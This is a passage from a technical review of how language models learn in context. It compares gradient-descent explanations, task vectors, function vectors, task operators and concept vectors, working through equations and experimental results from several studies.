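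### Gradient descent on activations

A rival explanation is that the model uses its demonstrations as a small training set. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. In this view, a transformer does something equivalent within a single pass, changing its activations instead of its weights.

For linear regression, one step is enough to show how this could work. Start with a linear model whose weights $w$ are all zero. Its error on the demonstrations is

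$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

One step against the gradient, with the factor $1/N$ absorbed into the step size $\eta$, gives the weights

$$w = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i$$

The prediction for the test input is therefore the similarity-weighted sum that Bakalova and colleagues' results in Gemma did not fit:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x_{\text{test}} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}})$$

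An attention head without softmax can compute this sum if the test input supplies the query, the demonstration inputs supply the keys, and the outputs supply the values. With the two demonstrations from the earlier example, $(1, 0) \to 3$ and $(0, 1) \to 5$, and $\eta = 1$, the gradient step gives $w = (3, 5)$, so the prediction for $(1, 1)$ is 8. The head gets the same answer from $3 \times 1 + 5 \times 1$ without storing $w$.

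This makes the two accounts harder to tell apart, since $w$ is a summary of the task that doesn't depend on the test input. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* likewise conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations, which would limit the mappings one vector can express. The simple rearrangement doesn't work with softmax, because each demonstration's weight also depends on how well the others match the test input.

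Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that training produces this solution. They trained a single attention layer without softmax on random regression problems with ten dimensions and ten demonstrations. The layer's predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly, including on inputs outside the training range. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the ones they had worked out by hand.

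The match is less exact in models closer to real transformers. Models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues matched them by also transforming the inputs at each step, but they had to tune ten additional numbers for a five-layer model. The match was worse with softmax. The blog post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* argues that this freedom to adjust the method weakens the evidence that deeper models use gradient descent.

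Even for linear regression, researchers disagree about which algorithm the deeper models use. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proposes a form of gradient descent that rescales the gradient to suit the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the models use a method that also takes into account the curvature of the error, rather than gradient descent.

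### The dispute over language models

The regression models were trained only on regression problems, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that results from the regression models are weak evidence about language models. They also give three arguments, of varying strength, based on real language models.

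Their weakest argument is that the real query and key matrices are much less sparse than those in the hand-built solution, where more than 99.99% of the entries would be zero at the size of LLaMA 7B. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only the product of the two matrices matters, and many dense pairs have the same product.

Sensitivity to the order of the demonstrations is a better argument. The sum in the formula is the same in any order, but language models often change their answers when the order changes. This rules out gradient descent on all the demonstrations at once. Methods that process one demonstration at a time depend on order, but Shen and colleagues found that fine-tuning with two common variants of gradient descent was much less sensitive to it than in-context learning in LLaMA 7B.

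They also fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the same one to eight demonstrations that they put in its prompt. The model's ten most likely words overlapped less between fine-tuning and in-context learning than between two prompts that gave the same demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On a news classification task, its accuracy was 42% with eight demonstrations and 69% with 512.

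This is good evidence against the strong claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model. A weaker claim is that a transformer contains a small internal model and updates only that. Shen and colleagues tested the weaker claim by fine-tuning the value matrix of a single layer, but they could not search every part of the network. They concluded in 2024 that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

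*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* points out that a regression prompt contains all the information needed for the answer, whereas a prompt about capital cities mainly identifies a task the model already knows. For the capital cities prompt, it isn't obvious what error the model would reduce by gradient descent.

### Similarity and clarity

In the gradient-descent formula, a demonstration's weight depends only on how similar its input is to the test input. The preference for clear demonstrations that Wang and colleagues found is different because a demonstration's clarity depends on both its input and its output.

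Suppose a prompt contains "let → let" and "make → made", and the task is to give the past tense. If the test input is "get", routing by spelling similarity would favour "let → let" and suggest the wrong answer, "get". If the test input is "take", it would favour "make → made". Routing by clarity would favour "make → made" in both cases.

Changing only the test input can therefore distinguish the two explanations. When Wang and colleagues did this, the results favoured routing by clarity on most of their ambiguous tasks. Raj and Reddy's theory fits this pattern, since in it the demonstrations exchange information without access to the test input. The comparison does not rule out every form of gradient descent, because a model could first transform the inputs so that similarity no longer means similar spelling.

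## Where one fixed vector fails

In the gradient-descent formula, every demonstration adds its own term to the prediction, and an injected task vector has to replace all of these terms. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues propose that the vector acts like a single demonstration blended from the real ones. If so, a model can learn some tasks from several demonstrations but not from any one vector.

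### One blended demonstration

Suppose demonstration $i$ has the input vector $x_i$ and the output vector $y_i$. A blend with weights $\beta_i$ is

$$\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

With this blend as the only demonstration and $\eta = 1$, the formula predicts

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y}\,(\bar{x} \cdot x_{\text{test}}) = W x_{\text{test}}, \qquad W = \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top}$$

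The dot product is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of $\bar{y}$. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, so $W$ has rank one. Compare these two matrices:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $(1, 0)$ stand for "a" and $(0, 1)$ for "A". $M_1$ has rank one and turns "a" into "A", but it turns "A" into $(0, 0)$. $M_2$ has rank two and swaps the letters. The separate demonstrations "a → A" and "A → a" together give $M_2$. If we instead blend them with weights of 1, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are both $(1, 1)$, and the prediction for either letter is $(1, 1)$, an equal mix of "a" and "A".

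Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Since $x$ and $y$ are both outputs of the matrix, they are multiples of the same vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix to $y$ then gives $c^2 x$, which equals $x$ only if $c$ is 1 or −1.

To test this limit, they mixed tasks with their opposites, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". These are results for LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations:

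| Task | Demonstrations, one direction | Vector, one direction | Demonstrations, both | Vector, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense to gerund | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English to Italian | 84% | 78% | 70% | 47% |
| Present to past tense | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |

With the mixed-case prompts, the vector could produce the right letter but failed to distinguish uppercase from lowercase. It did much better on two tasks that are the same in both directions, scoring 98% on copying letters and 73% on antonyms. Dong and colleagues link these tasks to the two exceptions in the proof, $y = x$ and $y = -x$. The past-tense result is weaker evidence, because the model also did badly on that task with real demonstrations.

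The experiment shows a limit of task vectors, but the rank-one explanation is too strict if taken literally. A rank-one matrix can't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" either, unless the vectors for the two capitals point along the same line. Copying 26 different letters also needs a high rank, since the proof covers only one pair at a time. Yet the injected vector capitalised letters with 91% accuracy, so the later layers evidently do more with it than multiply by a rank-one matrix.

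The same results might have a simpler explanation. The vector comes from the arrow after a dummy input. If that input is lowercase, the arrow's hidden state may already represent "capitalise", which is wrong for an uppercase test input. This would give about 50% accuracy on the mixed-case task but do no harm on antonyms or copying, where the model performs the same operation in both directions. One could test this by always using a dummy input of the same case as the test input.

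Dong and colleagues derived the blend from simplified transformers without softmax, trained on regression prompts with empty tokens in place of arrows. In the solutions they analysed, the first layer joins each input to its output and writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations into every arrow token. Such a sum worked about as well as one real demonstration when injected into a prompt without any. But the arrow tokens did not improve the model's ordinary predictions. In the theory, they help only when training randomly deletes tokens, because the sums then serve as a backup of the demonstrations.

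In LLaMA 13B, an injected vector often did better than one real demonstration. It reached 85.2% on grammatical tasks, compared with 56.2% for one demonstration, and 73.5% on translation, compared with 57.8%. If the vector acts like a single demonstration, it is an unusually informative one. Dong and colleagues also tried injecting a different vector at every arrow of a prompt with four demonstrations. This helped slightly, as the theory predicts. On the two-way tasks, accuracy was 72.5% with several vectors, 70.4% with one, and 67.2% with none.

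### Task vectors that exist only when needed

A vector can also fail because the model does not keep its task vector in the same place throughout the prompt. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied this in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, using Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Their prompts used Todd and colleagues' "Q:" and "A:" format, so the same formatting tokens appeared in every demonstration, whatever the task.

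They ran two tests at each of these tokens on 14 simple tasks. The first used a linear classifier to identify the task from the token's hidden state. The second injected the hidden state into the matching token of a zero-shot prompt, with a separate search for the best layer for each kind of token.

After one complete demonstration, the classifiers identified the task almost perfectly at nearly every formatting token. But injection worked reliably only from the colon just before the answer, and accuracy from the other tokens was close to zero on most tasks. The classifiers also did well on nine list tasks that all used the same words, so differences in vocabulary can't fully explain their success.

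In Gemma 3 27B, classifiers trained only on the other formatting tokens could still identify the task from the last colon. They were always right except on list operations, where they were right about 75 to 80% of the time. Chance was 3%, or 6% among the list tasks alone. So the last colon and the other formatting tokens carry much the same information about the task, but at most of these tokens it isn't enough to make the model do the task. Someone relying on a probe would wrongly conclude that the model holds a working task vector at all of them.

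The boundary is not completely sharp, because some usable information is present earlier than the main test suggests. A hidden state injected at the first "Q" can affect the answer only if later tokens attend to it. Moving states from the colon after "Q" directly into the last colon partly restored performance on some tasks.

The vector at the last colon improved with more demonstrations on 12 of the 14 tasks in Gemma 3. The exceptions were counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. For example, the answer for colours in "snake, gold, indigo" is "two". The models got better at counting with more demonstrations, but vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of that accuracy in all three model sizes. The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, a process that a single injected state may not be able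 to restart.

### One vector for one subtask

The same study tested tasks whose answers have several parts. In one, the model had to give the opposite of the first word and the maker of the second, so that "opponent, iDisk" becomes "ally, Apple". A vector from the last colon usually produced the first part but not the rest. When all parts followed the same rule, as in giving three antonyms, it sometimes produced the whole answer.

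The information about the next subtask appeared at the comma before it. The researchers injected hidden states at the commas of the answer in zero-shot prompts and measured accuracy on the part that came next:

| Model | State from the colon | State from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
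| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

A comma's state also had almost no effect on the parts after the next one, where accuracy stayed below 2%. Even the best of these scores was lower than vectors achieve on a single task. The researchers suspect that the full representation of a subtask is spread over the colon and the comma.

This makes sense if the model can return to the demonstrations whenever it needs them. In a real few-shot prompt, each comma can attend to the earlier commas and outputs, so the model doesn't need to store every rule at the first colon. When a vector is injected into a zero-shot prompt, there are no demonstrations to attend to. However, the study intervened at one token and one layer, so it could have missed a representation spread over several layers.

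### Replaying the demonstrations at every head

Xiong and colleagues designed the task operator to avoid the restriction to one place. It uses the identity $u = w\,u' + b$, where $w$ is the share of a head's attention that remains for tokens outside the demonstrations, and $b$ is what the head copies from the demonstrations. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on eight demonstrations followed by an unanswered input. Record $w$ and $b$ for every head at every later token, including the tokens the model generates.
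2. Do the same for 32 inputs and average the results. Each fixed formatting token, such as those in "Output:", has its own averages. All tokens of the test input share one set, and all generated tokens share another.
3. On a zero-shot prompt, replace each head's output $u_0$ with $w\,u_0 + b$.

Although $w$ and $b$ are fixed, the result depends on the test input because $w$ multiplies the head's current output. Xiong and colleagues compared this operator with Hendel and colleagues' task vectors and with function vectors. For each type of vector, they used the layer that worked best on separate prompts, and they built the function vectors from 20 heads.

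| Model and task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reverse a list | 0% | 1.6% | 0% | 39.1% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, reverse a list | 0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, remove duplicates | 0% | 0% | 16.4% | 17.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, remove duplicates | 0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 74.5% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 86.2% | 89.4% |
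| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |

The lists were sequences of 5 to 12 letters. For example, reversing "d b f g d e" gives "e d g f b d". The smaller model reversed them correctly fairly often with demonstrations, but almost never with either kind of vector.

The results for removing duplicates are less clear. In the larger model, one function vector recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that demonstrations provide, so a fixed vector can sometimes support a long answer that depends on every part of the input. In the smaller model, the operator averaged 26.9% over ten random choices of demonstrations, and the function vector averaged 16.6%. The two look equally good in the table partly because of luck.

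In GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the demonstrations also showed the reasoning steps. The operator recovered 79% of the gain from demonstrations in Qwen3-4B and 62% in Qwen3-8B. Part of that gain may come from format, because the scoring looked for the words "The answer is", which were in the demonstrations but not in the zero-shot prompts. This format effect would also help explain why Qwen3-8B did worse than Qwen3-4B without demonstrations.

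In a transfer test, an operator taken from GSM8K raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 23.6% to 51.2%, the same gain as from an operator taken from competition problems. Xiong and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a reusable reasoning component, but a shared answer format could produce at least some of the effect.

### Which tokens need the operator

Translation and list reversal depend on the operator in different places. Xiong and colleagues applied it to only some of the tokens in Qwen3-4B:

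| Tokens with the operator | Translation | Reverse a list | Remove duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 67.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Formatting and generated tokens | 67.2% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| Formatting and test input | 66.4% | 18.0% | 2.3% |
| All three | 67.2% | 39.1% | 17.2% |

For translation, applying the operator to the formatting tokens was enough. For reversal, adding it to the test input gained 10 points and adding it to the generated tokens gained 1 point, but adding it to both gained 31. When limited to formatting tokens, the operator did not do much better on reversal than the older vectors, so its advantage on this task comes largely from acting on more tokens. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the letters in the test input and the output can all attend to the demonstrations, and reversal seems to depend on this.

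The operator needs more than a handful of the combinations of layer and token, though most of them matter little. When Xiong and colleagues kept only the most influential 1% of combinations, accuracy fell to almost zero on nearly all the list tasks they tested. When they kept 20%, the operator recovered most of its accuracy on capitalising and reversing lists.

The operator is sometimes more accurate than the demonstrations it comes from. Llama 3.2 3B reversed 31.3% of lists with the operator and 21.9% with the demonstrations. In Qwen3-8B, keeping only the top 20% of combinations raised accuracy at removing duplicates to 82.8%, also above the few-shot score. Averaging and pruning probably remove some noise. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the operator reproduces the original computation.

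### Why the additive part fails on its own

Xiong and colleagues' test of $w$ and $b$ separately seems to contradict their results for function vectors. Qwen3-4B scored 0% on capitalisation with $b$ alone at the formatting tokens, but 94.5% with a function vector, which is also purely additive.

One difference is what the researchers added. For the test with $b$ alone, they set $w$ to 1 and fitted a new vector, the average difference between the head's output with the demonstrations and with the demonstrations masked:

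$$u - u' = b - (1 - w)\,u'$$

This difference depends on the test input through $u'$. For a head with $w = 0.25$ and $b = (0, 1.5)$, the input $u' = (4, 0)$ has the correct output $0.25 \times (4, 0) + (0, 1.5) = (1, 1.5)$, so the difference is $(-3, 1.5)$. If another test input gives $u' = (0, 4)$, the correct output is $0.25 \times (0, 4) + (0, 1.5) = (0, 2.5)$. Adding the earlier difference instead gives $(-3, 5.5)$, because adding a fixed vector doesn't multiply the new $u'$ by $w$.

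The number of places where the model is changed also matters. The additive version changed every head in every layer at all the formatting tokens, so errors in early layers could alter the input to later ones and accumulate. Researchers built the function vector from 20 heads selected for their effect on the answer, and added it at only one layer and one token. A function vector also differs from $b$ because it contains the heads' full average outputs, including the average of $w\,u'$.

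The additive version seems to damage the model, since it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K to 34.9%, from 74.5% with no intervention. The 0% result on the five word and list tasks therefore doesn't show that the additive content lacks information about the task, because the model may be unable to use that information after so many inaccurate changes.

It is unknown which of these differences causes the failure. Xiong and colleagues did not report a test of $b$ in only one layer, or in only the 20 function vector heads. They also ran the separation on just one model, whose function vectors were inconsistent. Those vectors scored 0% on translation, although function vectors reached 36.7% in Qwen3-8B and 64.1% in Llama 3.1 8B.

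### In-context vectors

The task operator comes fairly close to reading out the model's own mechanism, because $w$ and $b$ are recorded while real demonstrations are present, without any training on correct answers. Some other methods for improving on a single vector get their advantage from steps that an unmodified model doesn't perform.

The 2024 method of in-context vectors adds a different direction at every layer and applies it to every token. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these directions as the first principal component of differences between hidden states.

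Results for in-context vectors vary widely. Saglam and colleagues found that they beat function vectors on 14 of 15 tasks with zero-shot prompts on GPT-J, scoring 40.2% against 23.4% on translation into French. Xiong and colleagues tested the method on four newer models, where it scored at most 1.6% on this kind of translation, even after they tuned its strength. The models, prompts and implementations differ, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

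In-context vectors reveal little about how the model normally works. They shift the hidden states of all tokens in the same direction, but in the experiments on Gemma 3 and Qwen3, a working task vector formed mainly just before an answer.

### Training the strength of the intervention

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, run each demonstration through the model separately. At its last token, they record the combined output of the attention heads and the output of the multilayer perceptron in every layer, and average these over the demonstrations. On a zero-shot prompt, they mix the averages into every token's hidden state:

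$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \big(\lambda^a_\ell\, \bar{a}_\ell + \beta^a_\ell\, a_\ell\big) + \big(\lambda^m_\ell\, \bar{m}_\ell + \beta^m_\ell\, m_\ell\big)$$

Here $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the model's current outputs in layer $\ell$, and $\bar{a}_\ell$ and $\bar{m}_\ell$ are the averages from the demonstrations. Gradient descent sets the four numbers $\lambda^a_\ell$, $\beta^a_\ell$, $\lambda^m_\ell$ and $\beta^m_\ell$ for each layer, using the labels of the same demonstrations. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so there are only 128 numbers to train.

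Across nine classification datasets, this method reached 75.1% accuracy, almost the same as the 76.4% reached with real demonstrations. Zero-shot prompts alone reached 58.1%, and Hendel and colleagues' task vectors reached 66.2%.

Much of the improvement comes from the training. Accuracy was still 74.4% when Li and colleagues used random labels to build the averages, but it fell to 46.9%, below the zero-shot score, when they used random labels to train the 128 numbers. Gradient descent can therefore supply the mapping from inputs to labels, so the averages need not contain it. When Kwon and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 2 13B with default numbers instead of trained ones, it reached 60.4%, barely above the 59.2% for zero-shot prompts.

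The method also does not exactly reproduce in-context learning on individual datasets. In deciding whether a sentence is subjective, it scored 73.8%, while real demonstrations gave only 52.6%.

One of Li and colleagues' comparisons is relevant to the failure of $b$ on its own. A version of their method that only added the averages, with positive trained strengths, reached 63.6% accuracy. Letting it also scale the model's current outputs, and subtract as well as add, raised accuracy to 75.1%. So adding vectors in every layer doesn't necessarily break a model if training sets their strength, but scaling the current outputs seems to help. This comparison used a different model and much simpler answers than Xiong and colleagues' tests.

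### Learned weights for attention heads

Todd and colleagues' function vectors give each selected head a weight of 1 and every other head a weight of 0. Saglam and colleagues train the weights instead, and build a separate vector for each layer from the heads in that layer:

$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar{a}_{\ell j}$$

Training changes only the weights $\omega_{\ell j}$, 448 of them in GPT-J. Saglam and colleagues used 10,000 samples per task and rewarded the model for answering correctly despite demonstrations with shuffled labels. On zero-shot prompts, the resulting vectors reached 53.5% on both antonyms and translation into French, compared with 35.2% and 23.4% for function vectors. They were best on every task except picking out place names, where function vectors did better.

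Saglam and colleagues present the learned weights as an approximation to those the model uses to represent a task, but the evidence for this is weak. The weights ranged from about −3 to 3 and showed no meaningful pattern. A transformer normally adds every head's output with a weight of 1. A negative weight reverses the head's contribution, which can improve the answer without corresponding to anything the model does.

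They also compared final hidden states in small models trained on regression, whose predictions broke down on prompts much longer than those in training. The learned vectors brought the distribution of final hidden states closer to that of a model working normally, reducing the divergence between the two from 1.10 to 0.30 for linear regression. But a model can reach a similar final state through different computations, particularly after training that rewards the right output.

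Other methods compute a new intervention for each test input. Adaptive Task Vectors train a second, smaller language model to produce the vector, and In-Context Routing trains a router to change attention scores. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, Adaptive Task Vectors reached 10.2% on translation with Qwen3-4B after training on 8 examples and 48.4% after training on 128. Because the second model is an addition, its success shows what the original language model can respond to but doesn't show how demonstrations normally affect it.

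### Matching the effect of demonstrations

Kwon and colleagues had proposed judging a task vector by how well it reproduces the label probabilities of a few-shot prompt. To improve this match, they replaced the fixed vector with a linear function of the last token's final hidden state. For 256 unlabelled inputs, they recorded this state without demonstrations, $h_{\text{zero}}$, and with them, $h_{\text{few}}$. They then found the matrix $W$ that minimises

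$$\sum_{j=1}^{256} \big\lVert h_{\text{few}}(x_j) - h_{\text{zero}}(x_j) - W h_{\text{zero}}(x_j) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

For a new test input, the method adds $W h_{\text{zero}}$ to the hidden state just before the unembedding. It needs no gradient descent because the minimum has an exact formula.

Suppose a positive review has the zero-shot state $(1, 0)$ and a negative one has $(-1, 0)$, and demonstrations change them to $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$. The changes, $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, average to zero, so adding the average vector would do nothing. A matrix that adds twice the first coordinate to the second reproduces both changes exactly.

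On eight classification datasets with LLaMA 2 13B, the linear method averaged 79.5%, compared with 70.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 83.0% for real demonstrations. Its label probabilities also matched those from few-shot prompts more closely. Because the method learns from the effect of demonstrations rather than from correct labels, it imitates in-context learning better than a method trained to maximise accuracy.

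But it imitates only the result. The correction is applied after the last layer, whereas task vectors and function vectors work best in early or middle layers and rely on later layers to apply them. We can't tell from $W$ which heads read the demonstrations or how the model combined them.

Kwon and colleagues also extended the method so that Qwen2.5 7B could use corrections from Qwen2.5 72B. The smaller model's average accuracy was 73.6% with its own corrections and 80.0% with the larger model's. On the subjectivity dataset, it reached 90.2% with the larger model's corrections, compared with 76.0% with real demonstrations.

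## Whether the same task gets the same representation across prompts

A vector can make a model do a task without being an abstract representation of that task. Suppose a vector taken from "hot → cold, big → small" makes a model answer "slow" for "fast" on a zero-shot prompt. The vector might represent "opposite", but it could also produce this answer if it represented something narrower, such as "opposite, in English, after an arrow", or something cruder, such as "an adjective related to the test input".

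We can test whether a vector represents the task itself by changing the prompt and keeping the task. If it does, the vector should be similar whether the prompt gives demonstrations or a written instruction, and it should still work when the questions are multiple-choice, in French or about a picture. Todd and colleagues showed that function vectors work in new templates and in running text, but they varied only the prompt they inserted the vector into.

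The model may have one abstract code for each task, or several codes for the same task that lead later layers to do the same thing. Or the vector may mainly encode the type and format of the answer, which can be enough for a simple task.

### Function vectors from written instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Create an opposing term". A larger model wrote up to about 200 instructions for each of 50 tasks, and they used the five that worked best for each task. To rank the attention heads, they also needed prompts of similar length that give no information about the task, as a counterpart to shuffled labels. They used random tokens, fragments of Wikipedia sentences and instructions for other tasks, and averaged the results.

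Demonstrations and instructions worked about equally well. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 84.6% with ten demonstrations, 85.1% with instructions and 7.7% with neither. Vectors from instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, so instructions, like demonstrations, produce vectors that can make a model perform a task.

But the vectors came mostly from different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, only seven were the same in the two 3-billion-parameter models and four in the two 8-billion-parameter models, though less than one would be expected by chance.

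This overlap may understate what the two mechanisms share. A head ranks high if it supplies what the uninformative prompt lacks. Shuffled demonstrations still show the format and the possible answers, while a fragment of Wikipedia shows neither, so the two searches would select some different heads even if the model had a single representation of the task. The effect of instructions is also spread over more heads, so a list of 20 captures less of it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a common representation.

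They also measured how much each group of heads helps with the other kind of prompt. These are the average rises in the probability of the correct answer for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Heads | Shuffled demonstrations | Uninformative instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 for demonstrations | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Top 20 for instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that instruction heads are more useful for demonstration prompts than demonstration heads are for instruction prompts, because the effects are 0.0037 and 0.0019 respectively. However, the top heads generally have larger effects on demonstration prompts. Instruction heads achieve 25% of the effect that demonstration heads have on demonstration prompts, and demonstration heads achieve 28% of the effect that instruction heads have on instruction prompts. Demonstration heads also achieve the larger share in the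 other three models in this comparison, so these numbers are weak evidence for the asymmetry.

Adding both vectors worked better than adding either alone in three of four models, which suggests they contain different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention.

Another experiment suggests that the two mechanisms converge in later layers. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, produced weaker instruction vectors. When Davidson and colleagues added vectors from the instruction-tuned versions to the base models, accuracy rose substantially in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, but not in two smaller Llama 3.2 models. Those three base models could therefore already use such a vector, even though they were worse at forming one from an instruction.

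### Representational similarity analysis

Heads can also be selected by criteria other than causal effect. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for heads whose output depends on the concept, such as "antonym" or "plural", and not on how the prompt presents it. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of similarity between vectors instead of the individual vectors.

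Let $v_i$ be a head's output at the last token of prompt $i$. For every pair of prompts, one calculates

$$C_{ij} = \cos(v_i, v_j), \qquad D_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if prompts } i \text{ and } j \text{ show the same concept} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The head's score is the Spearman correlation between $C$ and $D$ over all pairs. Spearman correlation uses the rank of each number instead of its size. A high score means that the head produces similar outputs for prompts with the same concept, even if their formats differ.

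Take four prompts, which show antonyms and plurals in an open-ended and a multiple-choice format. Suppose head 1 outputs $(1, 0)$ for both antonym prompts and $(0, 1)$ for both plural prompts, while head 2 outputs $(1, 0)$ for both open-ended prompts and $(0, 1)$ for both multiple-choice ones. The six pairs are:

| Pair | Same concept ($D$) | Head 1 ($C$) | Head 2 ($C$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
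| Plural open, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Antonym open, plural open | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antonym open, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Head 1 scores 1 and head 2 scores −0.5. If $D$ marked prompts with the same format instead, the scores would be reversed.

Opiełka and colleagues did this for every head in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their 1,050 prompts covered seven concepts in open-ended English, open-ended French and multiple-choice English. They summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and called the result a concept vector. For comparison, they built function vectors from the heads with the largest causal effect.

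The two methods' top five heads did not overlap in any model, and their top 20 shared at most four. The concept vectors clustered by concept, while the function vectors clustered by prompt format. For the same concept, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts.

The function vectors still clustered by format when the model had to answer a multiple-choice question with the word itself instead of a letter. The clustering therefore does not seem to be due only to the different operation needed to produce a letter.

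Two function vectors can be nearly perpendicular and still encode a concept in the same way if most of each vector encodes the prompt format. Suppose the antonym vector is $(5, 0, 1)$ for open-ended prompts and $(0, 5, 1)$ for multiple-choice ones, where the first two coordinates encode format and the last encodes "antonym". The last coordinate is identical, but the cosine similarity is only 1/26, or about 0.04. The low similarity therefore shows that function vectors contain a lot of information about format, but it doesn't rule out a smaller part that represents the concept independently of format.

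### Strength and generality

To see what the two kinds of vector do, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts with conflicting demonstrations. Each prompt contained three pairs for one concept, such as antonyms, followed by two translations from English into French. Given "salty" as the test input, Llama 3.1 70B put 49% of its probability on the first token of the French translation and 2% on "sweet". They then added antonym vectors taken from each of the three formats. The table shows which tokens gained most, in percentage points:

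| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French antonyms ("su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux"). The one from multiple-choice prompts made the model output an opening bracket, as if starting a lettered answer. The concept vector pushed the model towards "sweet" in all three cases.

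This example makes the concept vectors look somewhat better than they are, because Opiełka and colleagues had used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the strength of the intervention. Across the other concepts, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

Another test used prompts containing Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English prompts made the model favour the Spanish antonym, so it seems that the vectors encode the antonym relation and the prompt determines the language.

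Concept vectors, however, had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already shows, but unlike function vectors, they cannot make the model perform a task that the prompt doesn't show. The most abstract representation that Opiełka and colleagues found is therefore not the one that does most to produce the behaviour. They suggest that the concept heads might detect the task and the function vector heads carry it out, or that the concept heads might be a backup, but they have not tested either idea.

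### Translation into other languages

Translation is a useful case because its function vector could represent translation in general or only translation into one language. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, took vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish prompts and added them to zero-shot prompts in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each vector moved correct translations up the model's ranking in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Six to eight of the top ten attention heads, depending on the model, were the same for all translation directions.

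Removing the vector's direction from the hidden states also made translations into other languages rank lower, while accuracy on standard benchmarks changed by at most one or two points. The model therefore depends on this direction for translation but hardly at all for other tasks.

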